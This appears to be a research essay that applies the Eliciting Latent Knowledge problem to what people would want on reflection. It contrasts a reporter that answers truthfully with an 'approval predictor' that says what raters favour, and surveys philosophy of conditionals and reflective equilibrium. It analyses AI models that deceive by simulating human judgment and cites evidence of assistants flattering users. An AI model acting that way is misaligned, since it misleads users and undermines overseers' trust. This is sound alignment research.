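# Predicting what people would want on reflection: where the human-simulator analogy breaks down

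## The factual problem and its counterpart for wishes

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a machine-learning model to report what it knows about things its questioners cannot check. People train models by scoring their answers, and a score can only reflect what the scorer believes, so a model may learn to give the answers its scorers would accept instead of reporting what it knows. The two look the same whenever the scorers are right. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on making powerful AI systems safe.

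Their questions concern physical facts, such as whether a diamond is still in a vault. But people also ask models about their own lives, and some of those questions amount to "what would I want if I thought about it properly?" The same worry applies, since a model could learn to say whatever pleases people. It is much less clear that the same remedy applies, because the remedy is a model that reports the truth, and there may be no truth about what someone would want on reflection.

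### The vault

ARC's toy example, the SmartVault, is a building that guards a diamond. It has more sensors and actuators than a person could operate well, so an AI system operates them. The system's core is the predictor, a learned model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would show next if the vault carried out those actions. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. The system then searches through action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video scores best.

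Nothing in this loop depends on the diamond itself. A plan that keeps the diamond safe scores well, but so does a plan that lets a thief steal it while the camera still shows a diamond. More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues want a method that still works when the plans are too complicated for anyone to follow.

Their hope rests on what the predictor must already have worked out. If it correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond *because* someone has tampered with it, the tampering has to figure somewhere in the computation. So they add a second output to the same network, the reporter, which shares the predictor's working and answers questions in ordinary language. (They offer informal conditions, and no definition, for when a model counts as knowing an answer.)

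We could end up with at least two different reporters. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. Once you have observed some of the variables, you can work out how likely the values of the others are. The human's net might have a variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the vault" and "in the robber's pack". The predictor's net might have no such variable and only record what is at every point in space.

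The *direct translator* maps the predictor's variables onto the human's, filling in what the human should believe. To locate the diamond, it searches the points in space, sets the human's location variable to match, and answers using that variable. The *human simulator* carries over only the evidence a human would have had, the video and the action sequence, and works out what a human would believe from it.

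The post *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* has a compact formula for the answer an ideally careful human would give, which is close to what a good human simulator computes. Let *s* be a state of the world, *O(s)* what an observer sees in that state, *ω* what the observer has actually seen, and *q* the question. Then

HumanAnswer(*q*, *ω*) = Answer(*q*, P(*s* | *O(s)* = *ω*)).

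P is the probability of each state given the observations, and Answer turns those probabilities into a sentence. The answer depends on the world only through *ω*, so two worlds with the same footage get the same answer, however much information the predictor has about how they differ. The direct translator would instead compute Answer(*q*, *T(z)*), where *z* is the predictor's internal state and *T* translates it into human terms. Nobody knows how to write down *T* in general, as ARC acknowledges in its call for solutions, *Prizes for ELK proposals*.

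### A photo over the lens

The essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes a thief who tapes a photo of the diamond to the front of the camera. Suppose he does this so quickly that the footage shows nothing odd, then takes the diamond off its pedestal and leaves.

The predictor infers from the early footage and the actions that the photo will be on the lens and the diamond in the thief's bag, so the camera will show a diamond on a pedestal. Someone then asks the reporter whether the diamond is still there. The direct translator answers no, because the diamond is in the bag in the predictor's model. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage, and answers yes. In a second world, no thief came but the footage is identical, and both reporters answer yes. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* contains a similar pair of worlds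 with the same pattern of answers.

Training on the first of these worlds would be ideal, but nobody can label it correctly from the footage. ARC's baseline method is therefore to train the reporter on cases that people can judge with confidence, where a weak AI runs the vault, in the hope that it will generalise.

| What happens | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
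| No thief comes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No |
| A clumsy thief is visible taping up the photo, then takes the diamond | No | No | No |
| A skilled thief does the same unseen | Not in the training data | No | Yes |

Each answer that differs from the label adds one point of loss. Both reporters have zero loss on the first three rows, and would on a million more like them. A correct label matches the state of the vault, so it also matches the direct translator's answer, provided the predictor has the facts right. It matches the human simulator's answer too, because the label is what a human concluded from the footage. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network to lower its loss, therefore gets no signal that favours either reporter.

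Mistaken labels make the problem worse. If the training data includes the skilled thief and the fooled labeller writes "yes", the direct translator loses a point for truthfully answering "no". Better labellers don't remove the problem, because the simulator can learn to simulate them too. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest model, even when all the feedback is correct.

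### The job abroad

In the counterpart for wishes, a hospital abroad has offered Nadia, a hospital pharmacist, a job at nearly twice her salary. Her father is seventy-eight and lives a few streets away from her. She has a month to reply. She explains this to a model that has helped her with letters and plans for two years, and asks whether, on reflection, she would want to take the job. Raters then score the model's answer.

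A person's *reflective preference* is what she would want after better information and careful thought, as opposed to what she says or chooses now. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an early proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at, gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so in an obvious sense Fred wants box B, and he would ask for it if that one belief were corrected. Yudkowsky calls this a short "distance", meaning that Fred would readily agree if someone explained. Yudkowsky then asks what Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, would want an AI's code to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and different versions of him would probably end up wanting different things.

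Nadia's question falls between these. Part of it is like the boxes, since she may have misread the tax rules or the shift pattern, and a model that did not report the mistake would be a human simulator of the ordinary factual kind. But even if she has the facts right, she still has to work out how much her father's last years matter to her compared with work she would be proud of.

A *rater* scores answers during training. A *judge* is anyone whose acceptance counts as the test of an answer, including the raters, Nadia today, or Nadia in ten years if we go by her opinion. The distinction hardly matters in the vault example, because nobody thinks the diamond's presence depends on someone accepting that it is there.

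The counterpart of the human simulator is the *approval predictor*, a reporter that gives the answer a rater would approve of. Suppose Nadia's message is full of excitement, and raters like answers that match a person's mood. The approval predictor tells her that she would want this and has earned it. But the model also has two years of her letters, and each time she has lived far from her family, she has written about little except coming home. A reporter that used the letters would answer "probably not".

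As in the vault case, ordinary training examples would not distinguish the two reporters. Say a man wants to send his landlord a furious letter at two in the morning, or a woman is about to book the cheaper flight without noticing that it lands in the wrong city. Any sensible rater would expect that, on reflection, neither would want to go ahead, and a reporter that understands these people well would give the same answer.

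There is some evidence that people approve of AI responses that may not be in their interest. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, a commercial chat service, for signs that the assistant might be weakening users' control over their own beliefs and decisions. They found that it sometimes flattered users by agreeing with grandiose ideas, and sometimes wrote complete personal messages that users then seemed to send word for word. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common in conversations about relationships or lifestyle, the category that includes Nadia's question. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential to weaken their control. This is a correlation between ratings and how the conversations were classified, and the study did not measure what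 those users would have wanted on reflection. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) comes a little closer, because it separates how well people rate an assistant from what they think or write after using it. It cites an earlier experiment in which sycophantic AI left people more confident of their own position and less willing to repair relationships.

### What plays the part of the diamond

Put side by side, the two cases match up like this.

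| In the vault | In Nadia's case |
|---|---|
| The diamond, on its pedestal or gone | **Hard to fill:** whatever makes it true or false that she would want the job on reflection |
| The camera footage | Nadia's message and whatever else the rater sees of her |
| The labeller | The rater |
| The true answer: "No, it is gone" | "Yes" or "no", depending on the missing fact |
| The human simulator | The approval predictor |
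| The direct translator | A reporter that would answer from the predictor's picture of Nadia |

The comparison is appealing because both reporters can please the rater, but only one seems to serve Nadia. It also explains flattery without supposing that the model means harm, and it suggests looking for something better in what the model has already worked out about her. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* treats questions about values similarly. It suggests that people may answer less accurately when asked whether they prefer A or B than when asked the same question in light of a particular argument. But calling an answer accurate presupposes something for it to be accurate about, which is the cell in bold.

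In the vault case, this cell is easy to fill. Christiano and colleagues think of direct translation as two steps, from the predictor's net to reality and from reality to the human's net. They admit that they cannot specify the functions involved, or even say why such functions should exist in general. Still, nobody doubts that there is a room in the middle, with or without a diamond in it. For Nadia, it is less clear what belongs in the middle. Her present state of mind is real, but it may contain no verdict on the job, which would explain why she is asking. What she would say after a month of thinking is a verdict, but that month has not happened, and somebody has to specify details such as whom she talks to and whether she visits the city first. Such a specification is a *reflection procedure*. Yudkowsky saw the need for one. He remarks that people have no display on the back of their necks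 showing what they would want, so we have to define a process that works it out. He adds that saying a process does this does not make it true, since the same could be said of a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads the waving of its leaves.

Even Fred's case leaves out some of the difficulty. Yudkowsky lists several ways of saying what is wrong with giving Fred box A: he would be disappointed when he opened it, he would look back and wish he had chosen the other, he wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and he would have chosen box B if he had known. These all favor box B for Fred, but the same tests may conflict for Nadia. She could be miserable through her first winter abroad and, five years later, be glad that she went.

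The gap also matters for training. *Split Personality Training* (2026), a method for giving a language model a second, honest persona, addresses the risk that the persona will only learn to predict what an outside reviewer would say. It therefore takes its training data from a source with information a reviewer lacks, namely the hidden prompts that made one response biased and another not. In the vault case, someone who had staged the theft could provide that information, but it is hard to think who could provide it for Nadia's wish. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which still uses ARC's pair of reporters, varies the quality of oversight during training so that the model can later answer as if to an ideal evaluator. An ideal evaluator of the vault is someone who can see the diamond, but we could not describe an ideal evaluator of Nadia's wish without already having filled the cell.

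ARC's report does not claim to cover such cases, so none of this is an objection to it. Christiano and colleagues restrict themselves to "narrow" elicitation, meaning questions whose right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was going on. They hope that if AI systems can keep people safe, everyone can leave "what do we want?" to their future selves. Applying the direct translator to wishes extends their idea and needs its own defence.

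We take for granted that the diamond is somewhere, that it is in only one place, that its location doesn't depend on who is looking, and that reporting the location doesn't move it. Each of these becomes an open question when we ask what Nadia would want on reflection. There may be no fact about this beyond what she wants now. If there is, it may not be a single fact, since she might favour the job after a month among her future colleagues and turn it down after a month with her father. It may also depend on someone's verdict, perhaps her own. Finally, reporting it may change it. If the model tells Nadia that she would want to go, and she believes it, she may change in a way that makes the answer no longer true of her.

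## What makes a factual answer right, and how far wishes qualify

If the reporter says the diamond is in the vault when it is in a thief's bag, the answer is wrong. ELK also depends on the claim that the model knew it was wrong. The worrying model is one that has worked out the truth and says something else, whereas a model that has misjudged where the diamond is just needs to get better at predicting.

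ARC has no formal definition of this kind of knowledge and doesn't expect one before somebody solves the problem. It can still test ideas without one. Someone proposes a training method, someone else describes a situation in which the method would produce a reporter that gives bad answers, and they then consider whether the model really had the knowledge to give better ones. In 2021, every proposal still had a counterexample clear enough to recognise without a definition.

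### Seven signs that a model knew better

ARC lists seven informal signs that a model knew a better answer than the one it gave. If a case clearly shows all seven, that is strong evidence that the model did. Here they are in plain words, applied to the diamond.

1. The question is unambiguously about something "out there" in the world, both in the case at hand and in the relevant training examples. "Is the diamond in the vault?" is about a stone and a building, whether the thief is clumsy or skilled.
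2. The rival answers are very different, relative to any uncertainty about the thing or vagueness in the words. A diamond on its pedestal and a diamond in a bag across town are far apart. A diamond balanced on the vault's doorstep would be a poor test.
3. The thing has observable effects, and people roughly understand them. A diamond on a pedestal shows up on camera unless something gets in the way.
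4. The model understands how people use the words. It can predict what they would say about diamonds and vaults, even in made-up cases, and it could answer correctly wherever they can tell what happened.
5. The thing matters to the model's own training task, which here is predicting the footage. A prediction that scores well if the diamond is in place will often score badly if it is gone.
6. Something in the model's computation reliably varies with the thing, and the model scores better because of this. It might be a group of numbers that changes whenever the diamond leaves the pedestal.
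7. That same part of the computation helped in this very case. The model's prediction scored clearly better than it would have if the other answer had been right.

The example of the thief with the photo doesn't quite show the last sign. If the footage is identical in every pixel whether or not the diamond is gone, the same prediction scores equally well either way, so the score is no evidence that the model used the diamond's absence. The example would show all seven signs if the photo left a sliver of the lens uncovered, through which the camera could see the diamond's glint on the back wall before the theft. The predictor would then leave the glint out of every frame after the theft and score better for it, but no labeller would notice the change.

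ARC does not treat the signs as necessary. A model might know the better answer even when some are missing, but people could reasonably disagree about whether the model knew it.

### What Nadia wants now and what she would want

To apply the signs to Nadia, we need a training task. Suppose the model learned by predicting what she would write next, letter after letter. We can then compare a question about what she wants now with the question she asked.

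| Sign | Does she want, now, to live near her father? | Would she want the job on reflection? |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguously about something in the world | Holds | Fails |
| Rival answers far apart | Holds, unless she is torn | Doubtful |
| Effects that people roughly understand | Holds | Doubtful |
| Model understands how people use the words | Holds | Holds |
| Matters to the training task | Holds | Doubtful |
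| Something in the model varies with it, and this helps | Probably holds | Doubtful |
| Helped in this very case | Probably holds | Fails |

A present desire qualifies fairly well. If Nadia wants to live near her father, she probably rings him most evenings, turns down weekends away and mentions him in her letters. People know that desires show in conduct like this, even though conduct has other causes. A model will predict her letters better if it tracks the desire, just as the vault's predictor does better if it tracks the diamond. Suppose the model correctly predicts that she will write to a friend tomorrow that she dreads leaving. Her message today sounds keen, and the model's answer is that she is keen. This is very close to the theft, because the model has inferred something about her that the rater can't see, but its answer is what the rater would believe. So the difficulty with wishes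 is not simply that they are in someone's head.

The question of what Nadia would want after better information and a month's careful thought is different, because that month hasn't happened and "on reflection" doesn't specify what she would do in it. The phrase caused no trouble in the easy training examples, because the man with the furious letter and the woman booking the wrong flight would change their minds on almost any reading of it. But the question also has to be unambiguous in the case at hand, and Nadia's isn't. The vagueness also affects how far apart the answers are. Although "yes" and "no" are opposites, the vagueness covers the whole distance between them if one sensible reading of the question gives "yes" and another gives "no".

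Her reflective preference arguably already exists as a disposition, in the way that a sugar lump is soluble before anyone drops it in tea. Whatever would lead her to say no after a month, perhaps a dread of being far away when her father falls ill, is in her now and affects what she writes. But the verdict she would reach by weighing that dread against everything else has no further effect on this week's letters. A model that keeps track of the dread will predict the letters better, but also working out the verdict would not improve its predictions. The model may therefore have the ingredients of an answer without ever having computed it, in which case there is no latent knowledge of the answer to elicit.

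If Nadia really took the month and the model had to predict the letters she wrote at the end, her verdict would be an event with effects of its own, and a model that foresaw it could lie about it. But predicting those letters is easier than answering her question. What she says on the thirtieth day may reflect a bad night's sleep or a mistake about the tax rules.

ARC is unsure whether people can reasonably ask a model how they would answer a question next week if the model took some action now. Its main reason for hope is that any agent that plans far ahead already has to consider such possibilities, at least implicitly, but that reason doesn't apply to a model that only predicts letters.

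The sign about language holds, since a model can use the phrase "on reflection" much as people do, but this gives little reassurance. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* gives the example that a model learning from internet text has no incentive to develop a concept of what is "actually" a tree, as distinct from the human concept. Similarly, a model that has learned how people talk about their considered wishes is well placed to predict what a rater will accept, which is all an approval predictor has to do.

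There may still be a fact about what Nadia would want, because such a fact can exist without these signs. But if the model's output were "yes", nobody could use the signs to show that it was more reliable than her own judgment.

### Narrow elicitation and its border cases

ARC confines itself to narrow elicitation, which excludes cases like Nadia's. A narrow question must have an unambiguous right answer and must already mean something to the person asking it. The model doesn't have to teach anyone new concepts, or mention important events that people have no way of asking about.

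The reporter must distinguish the history people expect from other histories that would look the same. Suppose a camera shows a woman who looks just as she did yesterday. People assume this is because she is the same woman and people don't change much overnight. If someone has kidnapped her and put a double in her place, the reporter must not give that explanation. But it doesn't have to describe the kidnapping, and ARC would even accept "it just happened by chance".

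This is a modest aim, but eliciting answers that people can't check remains hard. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets around three realistic difficulties for methods that try to do this, and found no technique that performed reliably well on them.

Narrow questions can be about minds. In one of ARC's examples, Alice asks Bob for the capital of France and he says "Paris". If a tiny machine in his brain worked out the answer and made him say it, the explanation that he learned it at school would be plainly wrong. Narrow questions don't cover subtler influences. Someone clever might talk a person into a position that she wouldn't really endorse, and people understand too little about how conversations change them to distinguish this from ordinary noise. So narrow elicitation might not reveal that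 a recruiter had manipulated Nadia into wanting the job.

ARC discusses several border cases, and two of them bear on wishes. The first is miasma, the bad air that people once blamed for disease. Suppose a model has learned that viruses cause flu, but its overseers believe in miasma. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and the overseers ask whether miasma was present. Intuitively, the right answer is yes, because something real caused the pattern they use the word to explain. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, the right answer would be no, even though the overseers would see the same pattern. ARC is tentative about this. It regards the right answer as a matter for philosophy, and it would not accept a case about miasma as a counterexample to a training method, because the concept isn't rich enough to support clear statements.

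"What she would want on reflection" may be a concept like this. People notice that someone who discovers a mistake often changes her mind and is glad of it, and they say she really wanted the other thing all along. They are describing something real when Fred asks for the wrong box. A salesman who keeps a customer up until three in the morning can produce a similar change of mind, but most of us wouldn't count it as showing what the customer really wanted, just as we wouldn't count the poisoner's work as miasma. The concept works well enough in both cases, but it may have too little content to yield any answer about Nadia's job.

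The second border case is a strawberry that an AI makes from scratch and puts on a plate. ARC doesn't expect the reporter to answer "is that really a strawberry?", because it is unclear which patterns of atoms count. Questions about its history are more promising, such as whether someone picked it from a plant and whether that plant grew from the seed of an earlier one. An ordinary strawberry's history should eventually lead back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual, but the strawberry made from scratch has no such history.

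ARC says this mirrors its hope for how we might tell whether human reflection is working correctly. In Nadia's case, a reporter that couldn't report what she would want might still report whether the recruiter lied about the shifts, or whether the friend who persuaded her was earning a commission. These facts are much like the diamond's location, and they can show that her thinking went wrong somewhere. They would not help her choose between two ways of thinking it over if neither went wrong.

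Questions about value fall even further outside narrow elicitation. ARC puts "How good are the consequences of action A?" "way outside the scope", although asking the model this would be the natural way to use a solution to ELK. Judging the distant future would take facts that narrow elicitation can't explain to us and concepts that people don't yet have, for instance to decide whether some alien form of life matters morally. ARC's proposal leaves such judgments to a chain of wiser future selves. It assumes that a model can do basic reasoning about what people want, which is far less than a direct translator for values would have to do.

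### Whether factual questions depend on values too

Miles (2022), in *Robert Miles's Shortform*, argues that even factual questions are less secure than they seem. ELK is meant to rely on human concepts and leave value judgments to humans, so its training questions are like "is the diamond on the pedestal?" rather than "should we go ahead with this plan?". But plans can lead to situations so strange that our concepts no longer fit, and how people then revise those concepts depends partly on what they value. A model that has learned only our present concepts, from value-free questions, therefore can't predict how we would extend them.

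Yudkowsky made a related point in 2008. According to the summary that MinibearRex reposted in *[SEQ RERUN] Unnatural Categories*, people draw some categories around what matters to them, which can make it hard to decide whether someone is "alive".

*Implications of automated ontology identification* gives a more everyday example. The organisers of a paragliding event distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots, and there was a fact about which pilots had licences. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without the local licence. The organisers could have adjusted their categories in several reasonable ways, and they chose one based on what they wanted the categories for.

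The same post tries to turn the worry into an argument by absurdity. Suppose a method takes human answers to a set of easy cases and produces a reporter that never says "yes" when the right answer is "no", and that correctly says "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. We can add that new case to the easy set and run the method again. Each round adds cases without adding errors. If we can always find a predictor that makes another round possible, the process stops only when the reporter answers every case correctly, including those where people would have to revise their concepts. That would take information about human values that the training questions did not contain and that has no other apparent source.

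According to the post, this is not a formal proof of impossibility. Several commenters object to the assumption that another round is always possible, because it would require the easy cases to contain enough information to settle all the others. Another commenter says that the reporter doesn't need an answer for everything, since it could say "ambiguous" in the strange cases and a planner could aim for outcomes where the diamond is clearly safe. This is essentially the narrow-elicitation reply, on which only unambiguous failures count.

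*Implications of automated ontology identification* anticipates this and argues that knowing when to stop also takes knowledge of our values. In an example from the discussion below it, robotic surgery turns a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Its organs all work perfectly, but it can't digest any food on Earth, so it starves. If the surgeon's model can report only whether the dog is "healthy", it would need to detect that this operation stretches the word too far. Yet nobody would mind if we mirrored the diamond, and we would say it was still in the vault. To treat the two cases differently, the model seems to need information about what we value in dogs and in diamonds.

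This shows that values help to decide how we extend a word like "healthy", but not that the facts about the dog depend on them. As acknowledged in the discussion, the owner could ask whether the dog will be able to eat, and that has a straightforward answer. Her values affect which question she asks, but the answer to it depends only on the dog.

Nadia can also ask more precise questions, such as what she would say after a month among her future colleagues, or after a month with her father. If the model could answer both and the answers differed, she would have to decide which to go by. She might have a reason to prefer one, for instance if she believes that she thinks more clearly away from home. But much of the decision would depend on how much her father and her work matter to her, which is what she was trying to find out. The dog's owner, by contrast, already knows that she wants her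 dog to live.

Factual questions and wishes therefore differ in vagueness only by degree, though the difference is large. A job offer is enough to make a wish unclear, whereas the diamond's location becomes unclear only in something like science fiction. The narrow-elicitation reply works well for the diamond because so many cases are clear in themselves but impossible for a labeller to check. Wishes have such cases too. Suppose the hospital abroad will close within weeks of Nadia's arrival, and the model has worked this out from the hospital's accounts, but neither she nor the rater knows. Almost any way of thinking it over would lead her not to want the job, so a reporter that outputs "yes" because that answer would please her is unambiguously wrong. But the closure is what makes this case clear, and it is as much a fact about the world as the theft of a diamond. Once she knows all such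 facts, what remains of her question differs in kind from the question about the diamond, because she can't make it more precise without already having part of the answer.

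## Whether there is one answer to what a person would want on reflection

"Nadia would want *X* on reflection" is short for "if Nadia reflected using procedure *R*, she would want *X*." The month among her future colleagues and the month with her father are different procedures, so they may give different answers. Even one procedure can have several outcomes, because it leaves some details open. For example, "think for a month with all the facts in front of you" doesn't specify which fact she looks at first.

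### Four things to hear, in 24 orders

Suppose the procedure has Nadia hear from four people, one each week. Her father's doctor explains how much help her father will probably need over the next five years. The head of the pharmacy abroad shows her the work. An accountant tells her how much money she would save. A friend who made a similar move describes what it was like.

She could hear these in 24 different orders. Suppose also that Nadia, like many of us, judges what she hears later in light of what she heard first. If she hears from the doctor first, she spends the other three weeks asking whether anything about the job could justify leaving her father when he is about to need her, and she decides that nothing could. If she hears from anyone else first, she has begun to picture her life abroad by the time she hears from the doctor, and she asks how she could arrange her father's care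 from there. She could fly home every month and pay for a carer out of the higher salary, so she decides to go.

The doctor comes first in six of the orders, since the other three people can follow in 3 × 2 × 1 ways. So six orders end in "stay" and eighteen in "go". In every order she learns the same four things and makes no obvious mistake. The outcome still depends on the order, which is known as *path dependence*.

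Would Nadia want the job, then? That depends on what makes a sentence with "would" in it true, and philosophers disagree about this.

In *Counterfactuals* (1973), David Lewis ranks possible worlds, meaning all the ways things could have gone, by how closely they resemble the actual one. If several worlds in which Nadia reflects tie for closest, "she would want to go" is true only if she wants to go in all of them. Suppose nothing about the real Nadia makes one order more natural than another, so the 24 orders tie. Then "she would want to go" is false because she wants to stay in six of them, and "she would want to stay" is false because she wants to go in the other eighteen. It is true only that she *might* want to go and *might* want to stay. On this account, a bare "no" to Nadia's question would be correct but badly misleading, because she would take it to mean that she'd want to stay.

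Robert Stalnaker's *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968) evaluates the sentence at a single closest world. In any one world where she reflects, Nadia either ends up wanting the job or doesn't, so one of the two conditionals must be true. Stalnaker later handled ties by counting a sentence as definitely true only if it is true whichever of the tied worlds we pick. So it is definitely true that Nadia would want the job or would not, but it is indeterminate which. Even a predictor that had worked out how all 24 orders end could not settle the question, because there would be nothing further to find out.

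Other philosophers, including Ernest Adams and Dorothy Edgington, explain conditionals through probability. On their view, our confidence that Nadia would want to go if she reflected should equal the probability that she wants to go, given that she reflects. If we assume the orders are equally likely, this is 18/24, or 75 per cent. But her father lives a few streets away, and if there were an even chance of her hearing from his doctor first, the probability would be 50 per cent.

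| Account | "She would want to go" | "She would want to stay" | What a truthful reporter could tell her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | False | False | She might want either |
| Stalnaker | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | She would want one or the other, but nothing settles which |
| Probabilistic | 75 per cent | 25 per cent | Three times in four, she would want to go |

Under all of these accounts, a reporter should not give Nadia a plain "yes", although an approval predictor would if the rater liked that answer. The 75 per cent also differs from a predictor's 75 per cent confidence that the diamond is in the vault, because someone can open the vault and move that confidence to 100 or zero. If Nadia takes her month, she will reach a verdict by thinking in one order, but she could still have thought about it in any of the other 23.

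We could break the tie by writing the order into the procedure. Each procedure would then have one outcome, but we would have to choose among 24 procedures. Or we could ask which order Nadia would actually follow. If the doctor's surgery returns calls quickly and the pharmacy abroad doesn't, the worlds where the doctor speaks first are closer, and on Lewis's account it is true that she would want to stay. But this truth depends on how quickly a surgery returns calls, and reflection was supposed to free her answer from such accidents. So the conditional could be true without giving her a reason to act on it.

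### A self who knows everything

The order matters because Nadia learns things one at a time. One could try to skip the learning by asking what she would want if she already knew everything relevant.

Peter Railton defends a view like this in *Facts and Values* (1986). On his account, what is good for someone is what he would want himself to want if he looked at his actual situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. Railton's best-known example, from *Moral Realism* (1986), is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

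In the mid-1990s, several philosophers argued that there may be no single fully informed version of a person. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), points out that to compare two lives properly you would have to know what each is like to live, and that one person can't always know both. Part of what it is like to live in an Amish community, for instance, may be not knowing what other lives are available, and someone who has already tried those lives can't have that experience. Nadia has a milder version of this problem. Part of staying at home for good is never finding out what the job was like, and she would lose that if she tried both.

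Sobel considers having the informed self live each life in turn, without memory of the others, and then restoring all the memories. But the person who has all those memories must then weigh them, and it isn't clear why her reactions should have authority over Nadia. She would be a very strange person, with several lifetimes behind her, and Sobel suggests that she might see her actual self much as we would see ourselves after serious brain damage.

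Connie Rosati (1995) argues that people take in information from a particular perspective, and that their temperament and attachments affect what they notice and how strongly it moves them. A timid person and a bold one could know the same facts about a city and appreciate different things in it. Nobody can appreciate from a single point of view everything that could be appreciated from all of them. Don Loeb (1995) argues that there can be different ways of becoming fully informed, and that they needn't produce the same desires. The 24 orders illustrate this difficulty.

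Railton's account has some answers to this. He asks what the informed self would want her ordinary self to want, given that the ordinary self will stay ordinary, and not what the informed self wants for herself. So it doesn't matter if the all-knowing Nadia would be bored in any pharmacy. The truth about Lonnie depends on how dehydrated he is and how his body deals with milk, not on an imaginary event, and the informed Lonnie is a way of describing what those facts imply.

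This second answer works for Lonnie because the facts about his body all favour clear fluids. The corresponding facts about Nadia include how much she loves her father, how much she wants the work, and her habit of judging everything by what she hears first. These explain why she would stay after one month and go after another, but they don't favour either month.

An idealizing theorist could accept this and say that neither option is better for her when her informed selves disagree, or, more ambitiously, he could expect the disagreement to disappear with enough reflection. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith holds that fully rational people would converge in what they want. He may be right, but this answer to Nadia depends on a prediction about what people would want under conditions that nobody has observed.

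Even if Nadia should choose the procedure herself, since it is her wish, her choice may not settle the question. She may be as torn about how to think as she is about the job, or she may choose badly. If she decided to make up her mind over a weekend without ringing the doctor, a friend could reasonably tell her that she wouldn't want to decide that way if she thought about it. We would then need to know what she would want, on reflection, about how to reflect.

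Suppose instead that we ask the Nadias who have finished reflecting which procedure was right. Those who heard the doctor first say that a decision like this should start with the person who needs you. The others say that if they had started there, they would have decided out of guilt. Each group endorses the procedure it followed, but a convert to a cult would also say that she had been right to attend the meetings, so we can't use these endorsements to decide which procedure to trust.

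### Simulated reflection

Nobody can send the same Nadia through 24 different months, but philosophers have simulated something similar using models of *reflective equilibrium*. In this method, a person adjusts their particular judgments and general principles to each other until they fit.

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned this into a procedure that a computer can follow. The agent has a set of commitments *C* (sentences it accepts) and a theory *T* (a set of principles). It starts with commitments *C*₀ and scores each combination as

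*Z*(*C*, *T* | *C*₀) = *α*_A · *A*(*C*, *T*) + *α*_S · *S*(*T*) + *α*_F · *F*(*C* | *C*₀).

*A* measures how well the theory accounts for the commitments. *S* is higher when a few principles imply many sentences, and *F* is higher when the agent has given up little of its initial commitments. The three weights add up to one. The agent picks the theory that scores best with its current commitments, then picks the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats until nothing changes. If two options tie, it chooses at random.

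In one of their examples, the agent starts by accepting five sentences, *s*₃ to *s*₇. Two other sentences could serve as principles. The principle *s*₁ implies *s*₃, *s*₄ and *s*₅ but contradicts *s*₆, while *s*₂ implies *s*₅, *s*₆ and *s*₇ but contradicts *s*₄. We could think of *s*₁ as "family comes first" and *s*₂ as "do the best work you can". By symmetry, the two principles do equally well, so a random choice determines which one the agent ends up with. The agent finishes either accepting *s*₄ and rejecting *s*₆ or the reverse, and both end states have the highest possible score.

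In a larger test with 500 random starting points, Beisbart and colleagues found that 95 per cent of runs ended in a state with the highest possible score. Those runs did not necessarily converge on the same state, because more than one state can have that score. In the symmetrical example, two states do, and reaching either counts as a success.

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, measured convergence in 13,000 randomly generated networks of arguments, each linking seven sentences and their negations. He gave each network two random starting points. He counted only end states with the highest score in which the theory implied exactly what the agent accepted, so unfinished reflection could not explain any disagreement. Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one such state, and 10,440 of these (about 77 per cent) led to only one. Agents who started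 in different places usually reached different answers, even when each had only one possible answer. Of the 2,444 such pairs, 648, or just over a quarter, had the same answer.

The 77 per cent is the more relevant figure for Nadia, who starts from one set of attitudes. The lower figure also matters if her attitudes differ between good days and bad days. But neither figure is an estimate about people, because the simulation used only seven sentences and they had no content. More importantly, path dependence in the model comes only from random choices between tied options. The agent surveys all its options at every step and never encounters one thing before another, so the simulation leaves out what distinguishes the 24 orders.

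Freivogel also looked at the fear that reflection could justify anything. For 30 networks, he tried every possible starting point, 2,186 in each. Typically about 870 of them led to a fully satisfactory end state, but there were only about 22 different end states. Yet in every network, each sentence was accepted in some end state and rejected in another. End states reached from a single starting point disagreed this much in only 8 of 30,879 cases.

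Agreement also depended on the weights. More pairs of end states were compatible when the agent gave more weight to having a simple, powerful theory. I would be wary of recommending that weighting to Nadia. If she insisted on one principle to cover both her father and her work, she might well reach a firmer answer, but only by discarding part of what she cares about. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) have since compared four versions of the model to study how its behaviour depends on such choices.

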